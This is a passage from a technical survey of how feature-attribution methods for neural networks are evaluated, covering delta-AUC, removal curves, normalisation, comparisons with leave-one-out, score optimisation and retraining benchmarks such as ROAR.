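Large differences between models remained after normalisation. DecompX is a method that traces each token's contribution through a transformer. On the longer Yelp reviews, its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT and 0.44 for a RoBERTa, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that assumptions shared by most attribution methods, such as that features are independent, don't hold for this RoBERTa, but they haven't tested this.

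### Does normalisation work for delta-AUC?

Edin and colleagues normalise the scores from the two removal orders separately, but not the difference between them. If we subtract normalised sufficiency from normalised comprehensiveness, the lowest drop cancels, which leaves delta-AUC divided by the range. This works for the two linear models, where the correct attribution gets 1 in both.

Normalisation doesn't work for the models with pairs. Their range is 0.275, but no ranking has a delta-AUC above 0.20, so the best possible attribution gets a normalised delta-AUC of only 0.73. This is because the ordering that makes the model's score fall fastest isn't the reverse of the one that makes it fall slowest, and an attribution provides a single ranking that is used in both directions. The maximum therefore still depends on the interactions in the model, which is the kind of dependence normalisation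 was supposed to remove.

A better divisor is the highest delta-AUC that any ranking can reach on that input. The lowest is its negative, so one search is enough. Beam search can do this because each step's contribution to delta-AUC depends only on which units are in the top $k$. That contribution is the score with only those units kept, minus the score with only those units removed, so each candidate requires two model runs instead of one.

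The normalised score would still have two problems. It is undefined when all the units contribute equally, because the highest delta-AUC is then zero, and it would be erratic when their contributions are nearly equal. The search may also find an odd sequence of mask tokens that makes the model's score drop sharply because of how the model handles masked text. That sequence would then set the maximum, and a good attribution would look mediocre by comparison.

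Normalisation also can't fix a test in which the replacement itself severely disrupts the model. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were about equal, so delta-AUC was near zero. The researchers suspect that a few end-of-text tokens in mid-sentence were enough to change the output, regardless of which words were replaced.

### Disagreement with leave-one-out

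Delta-AUC and another simple test of the same model can also rank two attributions in opposite orders. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP on BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance back only through the values, the vectors that attention mixes together. AttnLRP also passes relevance back through the attention weights and the softmax function that produces them.

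For each text, they measured how strongly the attribution's scores correlate with leave-one-out scores and computed the two removal curves. SST contains single sentences, and IMDB contains whole reviews.

| Data | Attribution | Correlation with leave-one-out | LeRF area | MoRF area | Delta-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
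| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST | Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| SST | Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | Attention rollout | 0.04 | 2.85 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| IMDB | Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 | −0.72 |

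On SST, AttnLRP has the higher delta-AUC, but CP-LRP agrees far better with leave-one-out. On IMDB, CP-LRP does better on both measures. You et al. summarise their results by saying that CP-LRP lags behind on the removal curves, which is true only on SST.

The SST gap of 0.04 is also small, and they report no intervals for it. In their appendix, changing the rule in just one of BERT's twelve layers changed delta-AUC by almost five times that gap. Delta-AUC was 0.98 with AttnLRP's rule in the first layer and CP-LRP's rule in layers 2 to 12, but 0.79 with CP-LRP's rule in every layer. The correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 in both cases.

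More strangely, leave-one-out itself scores only 3.14 on IMDB, less than half as much as either version of LRP. Part of the explanation is in the appendix. You et al. computed leave-one-out one token at a time on both data sets. They also removed single tokens for the SST curves, but removed blocks of 16 neighbouring tokens for the IMDB curves to save computation.

This puts leave-one-out at a disadvantage. Suppose one block contains both "superb" and "brilliant" from the film review. Leave-one-out gives each word zero, so their block gets no credit for them and ranks near the bottom, even though removing it would lower the model score. LRP divides a fixed total, so the block should keep the credit that the two words share. The fair comparison would use a version of leave-one-out that removes a whole block at a time, but You and colleagues don't report one. They say that they hid tokens with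 the attention mask for leave-one-out, but they don't say how they removed tokens for the curves.

Redundant evidence separates the two measures even when the units match. Take a model with four tokens in which "superb" and "brilliant" together add 4 as long as either is present, "nice" adds 1 and "the" adds nothing:

| Token | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 2 |
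| brilliant | 0 | 2 |
| nice | 1 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by Shapley value gives a delta-AUC of 1.75, the highest possible, yet the Shapley values have a correlation of −0.17 with the leave-one-out scores. Ranking by leave-one-out score puts "nice" first and leaves the other three features tied. With the ties broken at random, the average delta-AUC is −0.25, slightly worse than that of a random ranking.

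Redundancy can't fully explain the SST results, though, because in this example it harms leave-one-out on both curves, while on SST leave-one-out had the best LeRF area. That may be because the token leave-one-out ranks last, which LeRF removes first, is by definition the one whose removal lowers the score least or raises it most. In a short sentence, the first few removals make up a large part of the curve.

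You et al. use leave-one-out as the ground truth for feature importance. One argument for it is that it depends only on the function the model computes. They show that AttnLRP doesn't have this property, using a model that multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. If the model multiplies the first two inputs first, AttnLRP gives the three inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in either order, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

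That is a flaw in AttnLRP, and delta-AUC cannot detect it. Every input with some of its features removed scores zero, so every ranking has a delta-AUC of zero, including both of AttnLRP's.

But a measure that always gives the same result for the same function can still be a poor guide to importance. Leave-one-out measures one change to the intact text, while delta-AUC averages over a sequence of larger changes, so the two can differ and both be correct. Leave-one-out is the better check for someone who plans to edit a single word. It also keeps the text closer to normal, although You and colleagues acknowledge that masking even one token may shift the distribution. Delta-AUC is better at crediting evidence that the text repeats.

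### The same difference from different curves

Subtracting the curves can hide a large disagreement between them. You and colleagues also tried AttnLRP with CP-LRP's rule in just one of BERT's layers. On SST, the version with this change in the fourth layer has exactly the same delta-AUC as leave-one-out:

| Attribution | LeRF area | MoRF area | Delta-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
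| AttnLRP with CP-LRP's rule in layer 4 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.78 |

Delta-AUC is no basis for choosing between the modified AttnLRP and leave-one-out, even though they suit different uses. The modified AttnLRP is the better choice for finding the words responsible for a wrong prediction, which requires a MoRF curve that falls early. To shorten texts before the model processes them, a user needs to know which words are safe to drop, and leave-one-out is better for that.

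Delta-AUC hides a similar trade-off between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. On SST, CP-LRP is better by 0.12 on the LeRF curve and worse by 0.17 on the MoRF curve, so AttnLRP has a slightly higher delta-AUC.

A good result on one curve may also have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) compared four attribution methods with a simple edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. The tests used a small convolutional network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and removed the first 100 of each picture's 1,024 pixels.

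On the LeRF curve, the edge detector shared the lead with deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. SHAP (here a fast approximation of Shapley values) came third and gradient × input last. The order was roughly reversed on the MoRF curve, with SHAP and gradient × input at the top.

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, an edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of flat colour, such as sky, and filling these with the mean colour removes little that the network needs. Second, in the MoRF order, filling with the mean colour changes the contrast of an edge without removing it, so the network's score falls less than it should.

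The other reason is that SHAP and gradient × input give some pixels negative scores, so their LeRF runs remove the evidence against the class first. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left the probability almost no room to rise. Both methods did worse than random on the LeRF curve overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 80% or lower.

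In delta-AUC's defense, subtracting the curves makes it harder to score well by accident. The edge detector's poor MoRF result would partly offset its success on the LeRF curve. Tomsett and colleagues report the curves separately, so their paper doesn't settle whether the edge detector's delta-AUC would be above zero. It plausibly could be, since networks do use edges. A positive delta-AUC shows that a ranking contains information about which pixels matter, but that information may come from the picture alone.

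### When a few inputs decide the average

Researchers usually report the mean delta-AUC over a test set. If they compute it from logits, which have no upper limit, unlike probabilities, inputs on which the model is extremely confident can outweigh the rest.

Suppose a researcher compares methods A and B on ten texts. A's delta-AUC is 0.2 higher than B's on nine of them and 5 lower on the tenth, where the logit is very large. B therefore has the higher mean delta-AUC, by 0.32, even though A scored higher on nine of the ten texts.

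The paired differences (A's score minus B's on each text) would reveal this. A 95% interval for their mean runs from roughly −1.5 to 0.9, so the data don't show which method is better on average. The interval is only approximate because the differences are so lopsided. A histogram of the differences, or a count of the texts on which each method wins, would show why.

Pairing also makes it easier to detect a real difference. For some images, the score drops quickly whichever attribution method is used. In Tomsett and colleagues' test, the MoRF results of different methods were correlated across images, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67 when the edge detector was excluded. If two methods have a correlation of 0.6 and equal spread, an interval for the paired differences is 37% narrower than one that treats the two sets of results as unrelated. Two papers that print a separate error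 bar for each method may therefore hide a difference that their data support.

Subtracting the LeRF and MoRF curves removes some of the same fragility, but more for some methods than for others. Across images, the drops in the two orders had a correlation of 0.77 for SHAP and only 0.11 for the edge detector. If the drops are equally variable in both orders, delta-AUC varies about a third less than a single curve for SHAP and about a third more for the edge detector, so one method may need a larger test set than another.

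Taking the median is a common way to deal with extreme values. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues benchmarked 17 attribution methods with 20 evaluation measures and found that the raw scores could be extremely skewed, so they took medians over models and data sets and compared the methods by rank. In the example with ten texts, the median difference is 0.2 in A's favour, but this hides the fact that A failed badly once, and in some uses that failure matters most. Also, subtracting the median MoRF area from the median LeRF area generally does not give the median delta-AUC, whereas the same subtraction with means always gives the mean delta-AUC.

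Another remedy is to divide each input's delta-AUC by the highest possible value for that input, but this changes how much each input counts in the average. Suppose the highest possible values are 10 on one text and 1 on another. Method A scores 5 and 0.2 on them, and method B scores 4 and 0.9. A has the higher raw mean, 2.6 against 2.45, but after the division B has the higher mean, 0.65 against 0.35. Normalisation can't change the order of the methods on any single text, so when it changes their overall order, as it sometimes did for Edin and colleagues, the change comes from weighting the texts differently.

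### A reliable average and an unreliable ranking

With enough inputs, even a tiny average advantage becomes statistically significant. If the paired differences follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, 10,000 images give a 95% interval for the mean from 0.08 to 0.12. That is strong evidence that A is better on average, but A would score higher on only 54% of the images, which is little help to a doctor looking at one scan.

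Tomsett and colleagues found this pattern in their data. The intervals around their means were so narrow that they are barely visible in the plots, but the results for individual images varied widely. They measured this inconsistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic used in psychological testing to check whether different examiners rank the same people in the same order. Here each image takes the place of an examiner, and the attribution methods are ranked by their scores on that image. Alpha is 1 if all the rankings are the same and about 0 if they agree no better than chance. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable.

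| Removal order and replacement | Alpha with the edge detector | Alpha without it |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF, mean colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| MoRF, random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, mean colour | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| LeRF, random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |

These are the values after 100 pixels, where each version of the test reached its highest value. None is close to 0.65. Random colours made the MoRF rankings much less consistent, perhaps because the filler adds random variation.

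Tomsett and colleagues present this as an illustration that such tests can be unreliable, and they warn against generalising from one small network. There are also reasons to expect delta-AUC to be more reliable. Alpha was still rising when the test stopped, from 0.29 after 20 pixels to 0.48 after 100 in the MoRF order with the mean colour, and a full curve would cover ten times as many pixels. Walker and colleagues found the difference between insertion and deletion more consistent across ImageNet pictures than either test alone. But Tomsett and colleagues didn't compute the difference, so their figures don't show how reliable it is.

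A low alpha may also reflect real differences between images, if one method suits pictures of frogs and another suits pictures of trucks. Tomsett and colleagues found that the results depended on the class, with frogs giving better MoRF and worse LeRF results than other classes. Alpha can't separate real variation between images from noise in the test. Repeating the test on the same images with a different random filler would help distinguish them, since a real difference between frogs and trucks should remain.

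Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same statistic, alpha, to a test that removes no features. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from the class being explained and two from other classes, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the two from the class being explained. For a ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. For VGG11, an older network with fewer layers, alpha stayed below 0.6.

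So a test of attributions can be consistent from image to image, at least on some networks. These alpha values aren't directly comparable with those for the removal curves, because alpha depends on which methods are compared. An obviously bad method makes the rankings agree more, as the edge detector did in the MoRF order. Fresz and colleagues also included a method that needs its own specially trained network.

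Consistency doesn't make their test a better measure of faithfulness, either. Fresz and colleagues point out that an attribution that marked a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score every time. The test also assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class, so an accurate attribution would score lower if the network used something in a picture of a car as evidence for "cat".

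Tests can also disagree with each other even when each gives consistent results across images. Klein and colleagues checked whether the faithfulness measures in their benchmark, including pixel flipping, insertion, deletion and ROAD, gave an attribution method similar ranks. On image data, the ranks were significantly closer together than random ones in only 44% of cases on average. The figure was 100% for expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs, and 11% for Score-CAM, which scores regions by masking the picture with the network's own internal maps. A high rank for Score-CAM on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence that it would rank highly on another.

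## Can a method score well by being tuned to the test?

Yes, though only some of the ways to do it are cheating. The most direct is to search for the ranking with the highest score. A method can also gain by computing its attributions with the same replacement for removed features that the test uses, and whoever runs the test can choose settings that favour one method.

### Training a network to rank the pixels

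In 2026, Møller and colleagues introduced Ra-NEM, a small network trained to output rankings with a large insertion area. They attach it to the classifier it explains, which stays unchanged. It takes the classifier's internal representation of a photograph and outputs a score for every pixel.

Because the insertion area averages over every number $k$ of pixels kept, training can use a few random values of $k$ instead of the whole curve. One training step goes like this:

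1. Run the classifier on a photograph and record the predicted class.
2. Run Ra-NEM to get the pixel scores, and add random noise to them so that training also tries similar rankings.
3. Draw $k$ at random, keep the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and replace the others with zeros, blur or noise.
4. Run the classifier on the result, and adjust Ra-NEM to raise the probability of the originally predicted class.

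The last step needs a workaround because a pixel is either kept or replaced, so a tiny change in its score usually changes nothing and the derivative is zero. Møller and colleagues run the classifier on the all-or-nothing mask but compute the derivative as if the mask were smooth. They use six values of $k$ per photograph, and training on 10,000 photographs took about 12 minutes for a ResNet-50.

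As the credit example showed, no single ranking can be best for every $k$ unless each best set contains the smaller ones. Møller and colleagues concede that this condition is "arguably unrealistic" for many real models. They reply that every method that outputs a single map makes the same assumption, but Shapley values don't, because they average each pixel's effects and aren't designed to make the top $k$ pixels the best $k$ to keep. Ra-NEM can still be used when the condition fails, since training then seeks a compromise ranking that keeps the model score high on average over $k$.

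A bigger limitation is that the training rewards only the insertion curve. In the film review, "superb" alone keeps the model score at 0.9. Once "superb" is ranked first, the position of "brilliant" doesn't affect the insertion area, so this kind of training doesn't favor ranking "brilliant" above "the". The position of "brilliant" does affect Delta-AUC, through the MoRF curve.

The table gives insertion area minus deletion area on 1,000 photographs that Møller and colleagues kept out of the training set, with blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. NEMt, an earlier method from the same group, learns to mark one set of important pixels.

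| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

On three networks, Ra-NEM came first of all the methods tested, but on VGG16 it came fifth. Møller and colleagues think this is because it predicts a ranking in one pass, without testing that ranking on the photograph. RISE, which runs the classifier on many masked copies of each photograph, takes about 3,000 times as long.

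Ra-NEM's lead on ResNet-50 is also less secure than it looks. Five more training runs with the same settings scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the table. With one value of $k$ per photograph instead of six, Ra-NEM scored 0.520, which is worse than RISE, so the order of the methods depends on how much Ra-NEM was optimised.

On other criteria, Ra-NEM's maps changed less than any other method's when the researchers added slight noise to the photographs. The maps also changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, as a faithful method's maps should. This is weak evidence, because Ra-NEM's only input is the classifier's internal representation, and scrambling that would change the maps whether or not the method is faithful.

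In a third, more informative check, Møller and colleagues replaced pixels with zeros until the predicted class changed. On ConvNeXt, this required replacing 21% of the picture with Ra-NEM's ranking, 44% with RISE's and 53% with integrated gradients'. Ra-NEM wasn't trained directly for this result, because its training rewarded keeping the top pixels and never removing them, but the training did use zeros as one of its replacements.

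### Searching for the best ranking of one text

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, skip the training and search for the highest-scoring ranking of each text's words. They use beam search to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. This is delta-AUC, except that they divide by the number of steps plus one. Their model is a RoBERTa that classifies sentences from film reviews, which average 19 words. They remove words by deleting them from the sentence.

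The search scored 0.720, ahead of LIME at 0.649, SHAP at 0.578 and random rankings at 0.006. When it kept just one partial ranking at each step, it scored 0.697 and took 0.4 seconds per sentence, compared with almost 5 seconds for LIME.

Zhou and Shah then checked whether the search had found better explanations or only better scores. They gave each sentence a random label, so its original words were useless for predicting the label, and then planted a clue to the label. The clue was a word such as "awful" or "excellent", a whole sentence such as "Not worth the money!", or a systematic swap, such as using "a" for one label and "the" for the other. A model trained on these texts has to use the clues to do well. The table shows what share of the planted or swappable words each method ranked at the top. "One label" means only texts with one of the two labels got a clue.

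| Clue | Search | LIME | SHAP | Leave-one-out | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Word, one label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Sentence, both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sentence, one label | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Swap, both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Swap, one label | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

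Against LIME, the search wins once, loses twice and ties three times. Its clear lead on the score has more or less disappeared. Zhou and Shah read these results as reassuring, since the search does about as well as the established methods, and that is fair. But the results give no reason to think that the extra 0.07 bought a better explanation. (The planted test has its own weakness. A model might need only "money" from the planted sentence, and a ranking that put the other planted words lower would then be right but lose marks.)

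Zhou and Shah also looked for a subtler kind of overfitting, in which a word ranks high because removing it happens to change the model's output a lot in one particular fragment of the sentence. They shuffled the rankings slightly, which should greatly reduce a score that depends on such accidents. The search's comprehensiveness fell a little faster than that of other methods but stayed the highest. This rules out overfitting that needs an exact order of removal, but not a general reaction to chopped-up sentences, which would survive the shuffling.

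### Is the score the goal or a stand-in?

If a faithful ranking means one with a high delta-AUC, then it is right to optimise delta-AUC. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts the score would use LIME, which is a less direct way to get a lower value. Under this definition, there is no good reason to use it.

Ranking first on a measure is only as meaningful as the measure itself. Zhou and Shah point out that every attribution method is the best on some measure, if only on "closeness to the output of this method". For example, leave-one-out scores a perfect 1.000 on a published measure that correlates an attribution with the effects of removing single words.

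If delta-AUC is only a stand-in for faithfulness, an optimiser can raise it by exploiting how the model reacts to edited inputs. Suppose four tokens contribute 3, 1, 0 and 0 to the model score, and the third is a comma. The model was never trained on inputs with a placeholder where a comma should be, and its score drops by 2 when the comma is replaced with one. Ranking the tokens by their contributions gives a delta-AUC of 2.0, but moving the comma up to second place gives 2.5, so an optimiser will move it. If delta-AUC defines faithfulness, the new ranking is better because the comma matters to this model, but if delta-AUC is only a stand-in, the gain just reflects how the model reacts to placeholders.

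Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, show how much a method can gain by being tuned to the test. They compared ordinary BERT classifiers with ones that had also trained on texts with most of the tokens hidden. One of their search methods tries random sets of tokens and keeps the one that scores best. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, this search found fragments that made the ordinary classifiers slightly more confident than the full text did. The best fragments it found for the classifiers with the extra training left them 15 points less confident than the full text did. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the best tokens it found lowered confidence by 56 points for the ordinary classifiers and 32 for the others.

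Hase and colleagues conclude that the scores are easier to optimise when the edited inputs are out of distribution. But the classifiers with and without the extra training are different models, and one trained on fragments may actually depend less on any single word. LIME's scores on BoolQ also fell after the extra training. The best search method's comprehensiveness there was 40% higher than LIME's before that training and 32% higher after it, so most of the inflation seems to have affected every method. Hase and colleagues recommend optimising the scores when the model has had the extra training.

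When a method wins on the score it was optimised for, the win shows that the optimisation worked, but it isn't evidence that the method explains better. The share of pixels needed to change the class is stronger evidence for Ra-NEM than its average of 0.494.

### When the attribution and the test share a replacement

Some methods get part of this advantage without optimising anything. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* removes part of a body scan by giving it the density of air, both when computing the Shapley values and when testing them. It also uses the same model score for both steps. The paper acknowledges that its results validate faithfulness "under the exact perturbation operator used to generate the explanations".

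The Shapley values estimate what happens when organs are replaced with air, and the test makes the same replacement, so it is a reasonable check on the calculation. A good result suggests that 1,000 or 2,000 sampled combinations were enough to get a useful ranking. It doesn't show what would happen if healthy-looking tissue took the organ's place. The study doesn't compare rival attribution methods, so the test doesn't put any of them at an unfair disadvantage.

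A method can beat its rivals because it replaces removed features the same way the test does. Blücher and colleagues found that matching the two replacements raised SRG by up to 0.07. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examined input marginalization, which removes one word at a time, like leave-one-out, but fills the gap with BERT's suggestions and averages over them. Its developers had reported that it beat leave-one-out, using a test that also filled the gaps with BERT. Pham and colleagues reproduced that result, then repeated the test with the words deleted instead. The table gives the area under the MoRF curve for the first 20% of tokens, so lower is better. The last three columns are versions of leave-one-out.

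| Data and test | Input marginalization | Cut out | UNK | Padding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT fills the gap | 0.492 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.497 |
| SST-2, words cut out | 0.473 | 0.424 | 0.446 | 0.437 |
| e-SNLI, BERT fills the gap | 0.282 | 0.333 | 0.364 | 0.324 |
| e-SNLI, words cut out | 0.391 | 0.251 | 0.374 | 0.280 |

Input marginalization goes from best to worst on both data sets, and the version of leave-one-out that deletes words scores best when the test also deletes words.

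Like other methods that fill gaps with fluent text, input marginalization often puts the removed word back. In "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98, so the method assigns the word a score near zero, even when the classifier's weights are random. A test that also fills gaps with BERT can't detect this mistake, because it puts "stepping" back too. Adding a LeRF curve wouldn't help, because removing "stepping" early would barely change the classifier's output.

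Ra-NEM's success owes almost nothing to sharing replacements with the test, at least on ConvNeXt. It trains with zeros, blur and noise, and the test uses zeros and blur, which could give it an advantage. But Møller and colleagues also trained versions with a single replacement, and on ConvNeXt the version trained only with noise scored 0.465, against 0.468 for the usual mixture.

### Picking the settings of the test

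You can also tune the test and leave the attributions unchanged. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat this as an attack and try it. They compare LRP, saliency and Kernel SHAP by the area under the MoRF curve. The attacker can choose among 18 versions of the test, which combine three patch sizes, three replacements (blur and two kinds of noise) and the choice of whether to normalise the attribution. All of these options are common in published work.

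One change can be enough. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, saliency wins with uniform noise (20.2, against 25.2 for LRP), and LRP wins with blur (19.3, against 23.0 for saliency). On PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays, the attacker can make any of the three win. Lower is better within each row:

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
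| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Across the four data sets, the attack made the favoured method win in only three of the eight cases where it wasn't already winning. On ImageNet, saliency stayed ahead every time, although its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3% to less than 1%.

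Wickstrøm and colleagues also report much bigger changes in the scores of individual methods, such as a drop from 25.2 to 7.9 for LRP on MNIST. These changes are less worrying than they look because the areas don't seem to be averages over the steps, so doubling the patch size would roughly halve them for any attribution. Dividing by the number of steps would remove that part of the effect.

Nobody has run this attack on delta-AUC. The 40 set-ups of Blücher and colleagues suggest that it would be harder, at least for the methods near the top. The choice of units could also be tuned to raise the score. In the study of body scans, *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations* measured how well the model's outline of the spleen and lymph nodes held up as units were removed. The area between the curves was 0.84 with equal blocks and 0.15 with whole organs. Some blocks overlap the tissue that the model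 is supposed to outline, so removing them ruins the outline. The paper warns that comparing the two numbers is not entirely fair.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods under every combination of settings and averages the ranks. Saliency had the best default score on three of the four data sets but the worst mean rank on all four. Overall, on a scale where 0 is best, LRP (0.29) and Kernel SHAP (0.31) were nearly tied, and saliency trailed at 0.41.

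The ImageNet figures are hard to reconcile with the attack's results. By the paper's formula, saliency's mean rank of 0.41 on ImageNet means some other method beat it in more than half of the settings, yet it did not lose in any setting the attack selected. The attack may therefore understate how easily the winner can change.

Averaging over settings is better than reporting one, but it takes more computation, and somebody still has to decide which settings to include. Three kinds of noise and one blur would favour a different method than one kind of noise and three blurs. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen collection could make manipulation easier. The ranks also ignore how far apart the methods score, and they depend on which methods are compared.

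### Tuning the attribution method

Researchers can use removal scores to choose an attribution method's settings. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, did this for a version of LRP with a parameter, γ, that controls how strongly it favours positive contributions over negative ones. They divided the layers of a VGG-13 into four groups and tried six values of γ in each. They tested every combination on both the original network and a rewritten one that computes the same function with fewer layers, for a total of 2,592 configurations.

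They scored each configuration by the area over a MoRF curve with blur, how well the heatmap stayed on the object, how sparse it was and how much it changed under noise, among other things. The best values of γ differed from measure to measure, and the heatmaps they produced looked different. High values in the earliest layers, though, helped with faithfulness, staying on the object and sparseness.

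Using the score to choose γ is reasonable, since LRP needs a value of γ and the alternative is to copy one from an older paper or pick the one that gives the best-looking heatmap. The rewriting also raised the faithfulness score of one LRP variant from 0.25 to 0.33 on DenseNet-121, a network whose layers are heavily interconnected.

Tuning makes a comparison unfair when researchers try thousands of configurations of their own method but run its rivals with default settings. Luck also raises the best score in a search this large. If all 2,592 configurations were equally good and their errors were independent, the best one would still score about 3.5 standard errors above its true score. The real figure is smaller because the configurations are tested on the same images, so their errors are correlated. Choosing the settings on one set of images and reporting the score on another removes the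 gain from luck. It doesn't remove a gain that comes from the network's reaction to blur, because the network will react to blur in the new images too. To remove that gain, the second test needs to replace the removed features with something other than the same blur.

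## Do retraining and other removal schemes give a better test?

Using a different replacement for the removed features only exchanges one kind of unfamiliar input for another. Several groups have instead trained the model on inputs with missing features before the test. But the resulting model is different from the one people wanted to explain.

### Training a new model on the edited pictures

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known version, remove and retrain (ROAR):

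1. Train a model, and compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top 10% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the edited training images, and measure its accuracy on the edited test images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.

If the attribution is good, accuracy should fall early in remove and retrain (ROAR). The companion test, keep and retrain (KAR), replaces the lowest-ranked pixels, so accuracy should stay high. ROAR and KAR correspond to the MoRF and LeRF curves, but they retrain the model and measure accuracy instead of a model score.

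The case for retraining rests on an experiment by Hooker and colleagues. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. New networks trained on pictures altered this way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

The table gives their ImageNet results for several methods. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The two middle columns give results with 10% of the pixels left in place. The last column is a rough delta-AUC for retrained networks, computed from the published accuracies as KAR minus ROAR, averaged over the five levels of removal.

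| Ranking | ROAR, top 90% replaced (lower is better) | KAR, top 10% kept (higher is better) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% | 0.0 |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 65.79% | −0.2 |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% | 0.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% | 0.6 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% | 28.1 |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% | 27.2 |

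The paper is known for the ROAR column, where three popular methods do worse than random. The same three beat random in the KAR column and do slightly better than random on the average gap. VarGrad has the reverse pattern. Removing its top pixels destroys nearly everything a new network could learn, but keeping only its top tenth is less useful than keeping a random tenth. Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects. A random tenth is scattered over the picture and gives a coarse view of the whole, which may be why random is hard to beat when only a tenth of the pixels is left.

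Hooker et al. dismissed KAR as a poor discriminator because most methods scored within a narrow range. That narrow range is a reason to report KAR alongside ROAR, because ROAR alone makes methods that are slightly better than random look worse than random.

### What the new model learns

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose a classifier of film reviews relies only on "superb", although "brilliant" predicts a positive review just as well. An attribution that ranks "superb" first is correct, but a new classifier trained without that word can learn to use "brilliant" instead, with little change in accuracy.

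Their demonstration on artificial data has a similar problem. Each example has 16 features that share a large noise term, and only four also contain a faint signal. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 features without a signal first, which they treat as the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only ROAR detected the bad ranking.

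But a linear model fitted to such data uses the 12 features to estimate the noise and subtract it, much as noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone that picks up only the noise. Removing these features ruins the model's output. ROAR still gives a good score to a ranking that puts them last, which is correct about the data but wrong about the model.

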